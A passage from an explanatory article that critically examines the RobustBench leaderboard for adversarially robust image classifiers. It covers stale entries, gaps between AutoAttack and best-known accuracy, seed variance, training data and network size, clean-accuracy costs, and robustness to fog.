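| ImageNet | 3 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | – | 58.92% |

The ImageNet figures are probably the best known ones, since the documentation uses that column for the other two datasets.

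None of the three tables contains a paper from 2025 or 2026. *VanillaBench* also found no model later than 2024 in any of the four tables it used. An outside index suggests that Croce and colleagues' code repository was last updated around March 2025. The project has not announced that it has stopped, and researchers still rely on it. In September 2026 *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* called it the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. But a claim to beat "the best model on RobustBench" now compares a defence only with models from 2024 or earlier.

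At least one stronger set of results is missing from the ranking. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports results for vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The largest model kept 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, 1.3 and 1.4 points above the best known accuracy of the current leaders. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 95.76% and 82.45%. The researchers made these measurements themselves, but the networks have ordinary gradients and standard adversarial training, so there is no particular reason to expect a large error.

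The ImageNet table also lacks the models from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), a CVPR paper on adversarial training with far more data and larger networks.

### How often the two columns differ

On most rows, the AutoAttack and best known figures are the same:

| Difference between the columns | CIFAR-10 models | CIFAR-100 models |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82 | 34 |
| 0.01 to 0.13 points | 11 | 3 |
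| 0.37 points | 1 | 0 |
| more than 2 points | 4 | 1 |

The five largest differences belong to three MeanSparse models, Kang's network and the Xiao model, whose best known accuracy is 11.10 points below its AutoAttack figure. All five have an unusual component that interferes with gradients. AutoAttack's warning applies to the Kang and Xiao models but not to the MeanSparse ones, so a reader can't rely on the warning column alone.

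If the CIFAR-10 table were sorted by the AutoAttack column, MeanSparse models would be first and third instead of second and seventh, and Kang's network would be fifth instead of 16th.

Two equal figures do not show that other attacks failed, since nobody may have tried any or reported the results. The 11 small differences on CIFAR-10 all come from three papers whose authors ran a further attack, MultiTargeted, on their own models. Lower results found by outsiders are not always added to the table. Xie and colleagues' 17 attacks left Bai's Mixing model with 67.07% in 2024, but the table of April 2026 still gives 68.06% in both columns and ranks the model eighth, when the lower figure would put it tenth.

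### Random seeds and small gaps

AutoAttack uses random starting points, so two runs on the same network may succeed on slightly different sets of images. Melis and colleagues' tests of APGD suggest that the effect is normally small.

The random seed used in training can matter much more. Each row on RobustBench describes one trained network, and training another with the same method would produce a different one. Li and colleagues found that with some TRADES settings, the seed alone determines whether the network masks its gradients. Most methods are probably more stable than that, but you can't tell from one row how stable a method is. Some researchers also choose the best version from a training run. Wang and colleagues, for example, saved the network that did best under PGD on 1,024 held-out images.

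Many neighbouring models on the list are separated by very small differences in accuracy. Between ranks 24 and 60 on CIFAR-10, best known accuracy falls from 62.54% to 54.92%, an average of 0.21 points, or 21 images, per rank. If two models give different results on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The top two ImageNet models are 0.12 points apart, which is six images if, as appears to be the case, the scores come from 5,000 images.

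Ordinary training choices produce differences of this size too. Wu and colleagues trained the same network with five values of the TRADES weight β, and its AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 70.69% to 71.31%. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two methods may therefore mean only that one team tuned its settings more carefully.

### Defences tuned to AutoAttack

A known, fixed test makes models comparable, but it also gives researchers something to optimise. Suppose someone trains 20 variants of a defence that are all equally robust. AutoAttack misses adversarial examples on 0.1% of the pictures for some variants and on 1% for others. The variant on which AutoAttack misses the most gets the highest score, and even an honest researcher will probably publish that one.

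Croce and colleagues worried about this from the beginning, which is one reason they ask for results from other attacks. The problem seems small so far for ordinary adversarial training, since Xie and colleagues' 17 attacks found little that AutoAttack had missed on most of the leading CIFAR-10 models. It is more serious for a method that adds a new component, as MeanSparse does.

### Training data and network size

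The leaderboard ranks complete models, and much of the difference between them comes from the amount of training data and the size of the network. These CIFAR-10 results show both effects:

| Paper | Network | Added training data | Best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi et al., 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 1 million synthetic pictures | 56.66% |
| Rebuffi et al., 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million synthetic pictures | 60.73% |
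| Rebuffi et al., 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic pictures | 64.20% |
| Gowal et al., 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 57.14% |
| Gowal et al., 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra data | 65.87% |

A larger network added 7.5 points in the first paper, and extra data added 8.7 in the second. Each gain is much larger than the usual gap between two training methods.

The "extra data" column can mislead, because it generally does not count synthetic images. The leading CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million of them but is listed as using no extra data, while the MeanSparse version of the same network is listed as using it. Readers need to check the notes under each paper's title.

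Wu and colleagues measured how much generated pictures help by training a vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated pictures and testing it with 40 steps of PGD. It kept 56.85% accuracy when trained only on the real CIFAR-10 pictures and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training pictures were generated. Longer training also helped their larger network, which reached 72.17% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the training data and 74.97% after 10,000.

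To compare training methods, a reader should therefore look at models with the same architecture and the same data. WideResNet-34-10 is a good choice because many papers use it. Among the versions trained without extra or synthetic pictures, the one that uses Mądry and colleagues' method has 44.04% accuracy, TRADES has 53.08%, and the best, by Addepalli and colleagues, has 58.04%. Better training methods thus raise accuracy by 14 points on this network. The leading model on the whole list is almost 16 points above Addepalli and colleagues' model, with a much larger network and 300 million more pictures.

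### The cost in clean accuracy

The ranking does not take into account clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images a model classifies correctly. MixedNUTS, sixth on CIFAR-10, has a robust accuracy one point lower than the model above it, but its clean accuracy is about two points higher. It might be the better choice for a system that faces few attacks.

*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of normally trained ones. The average losses, in percentage points, depend heavily on the comparison:

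| Dataset | Compared with the best normal model | Compared with the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The first column overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best normal models often have better architectures and far more training data. The second is fairer but approximate. About half of the models had no published figure for exactly the same architecture, so *VanillaBench* used a related architecture. It compares WideResNet-70-16, for example, with the smaller WideResNet-40-8.

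The clean accuracy that the leading CIFAR-10 model appears to give up for robustness depends heavily on which normally trained model it is compared with. Its clean accuracy of 93.68% is only 1.1 points below the normal network at the bottom of the RobustBench table, but 5.8 points below the best normal model in *VanillaBench*. The first comparison probably understates the loss, because the network in the RobustBench table is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images.

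### Attacked pictures that people also misread

The assumption that changes within the budget leave the true label the same may not hold for every picture. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, showed people some of the AutoAttack pictures that had fooled it. People got some of these wrong too, and some of the pictures no longer clearly showed the original class. The researchers estimate that human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%.

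The 90% is a rough estimate because the test was small. If it is about right, a perfect score on the CIFAR-10 table is neither possible nor desirable, because a classifier would have to give the original label to pictures that no longer match it. The leading model would then be about 16 points below the realistic maximum instead of 26. The effect on the ranking is probably smaller, since every model is tested with the same budget on the same original pictures.

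### Are AutoAttack's pictures too easy to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. It changes pictures so much, they say, that even simple detectors recognise nearly all of them, so in practice a detector would stop almost every such attack. They also found that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases, unlike the other attacks they tried.

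Any picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of colour to fine detail. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) explains that AutoAttack leaves no obvious visible sign but alters the strength of these patterns in a systematic way that a detector can look for.

RobustBench measures the robust accuracy of a classifier on its own, so the attack should be as strong as possible, even if its pictures are easy to detect. The objection is reasonable when estimating how often attacks would succeed against a system with a detector. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detectors, so a detector that catches its pictures may still miss those of an attacker who knows about the detector, as Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017.

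*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) mentions the criticism but still treats a top rank on RobustBench as "compelling evidence" that a method works. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many qualities of image classifiers, repeats the criticism and mainly uses FGSM and PGD, partly because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. A weaker attack produces larger differences between these models, but the differences may reflect how hard each model is for that attack rather than how robust it is. Huang and colleagues found this problem with short PGD runs on undefended networks.

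### What the benchmark does not show about deployed systems

Croce and colleagues state that a good RobustBench result does not guarantee that a model is safe in real use. They describe robustness to small, bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

The RobustBench paper also reports several weaknesses that the ranking does not show. Robust accuracy varies widely between classes, and on CIFAR-10 it is especially low for deer. Robust models' confidence scores are also a poor guide to how often they are right. The average error in these scores was 21% for the robust models and 4% for a normally trained one, mostly because the robust models were not confident enough. Rescaling the logits reduced the gap but did not remove it.

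Fog is another example. The project's documentation tests four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest level of artificial fog:

| Network | Best known robust accuracy | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom et al. | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Rice et al. | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Carmon et al. | 59.53% | 31.1% |

Adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that collection. But for a camera that has to work in fog, the network ranked last on the leaderboard would be a better choice than any of the other three.
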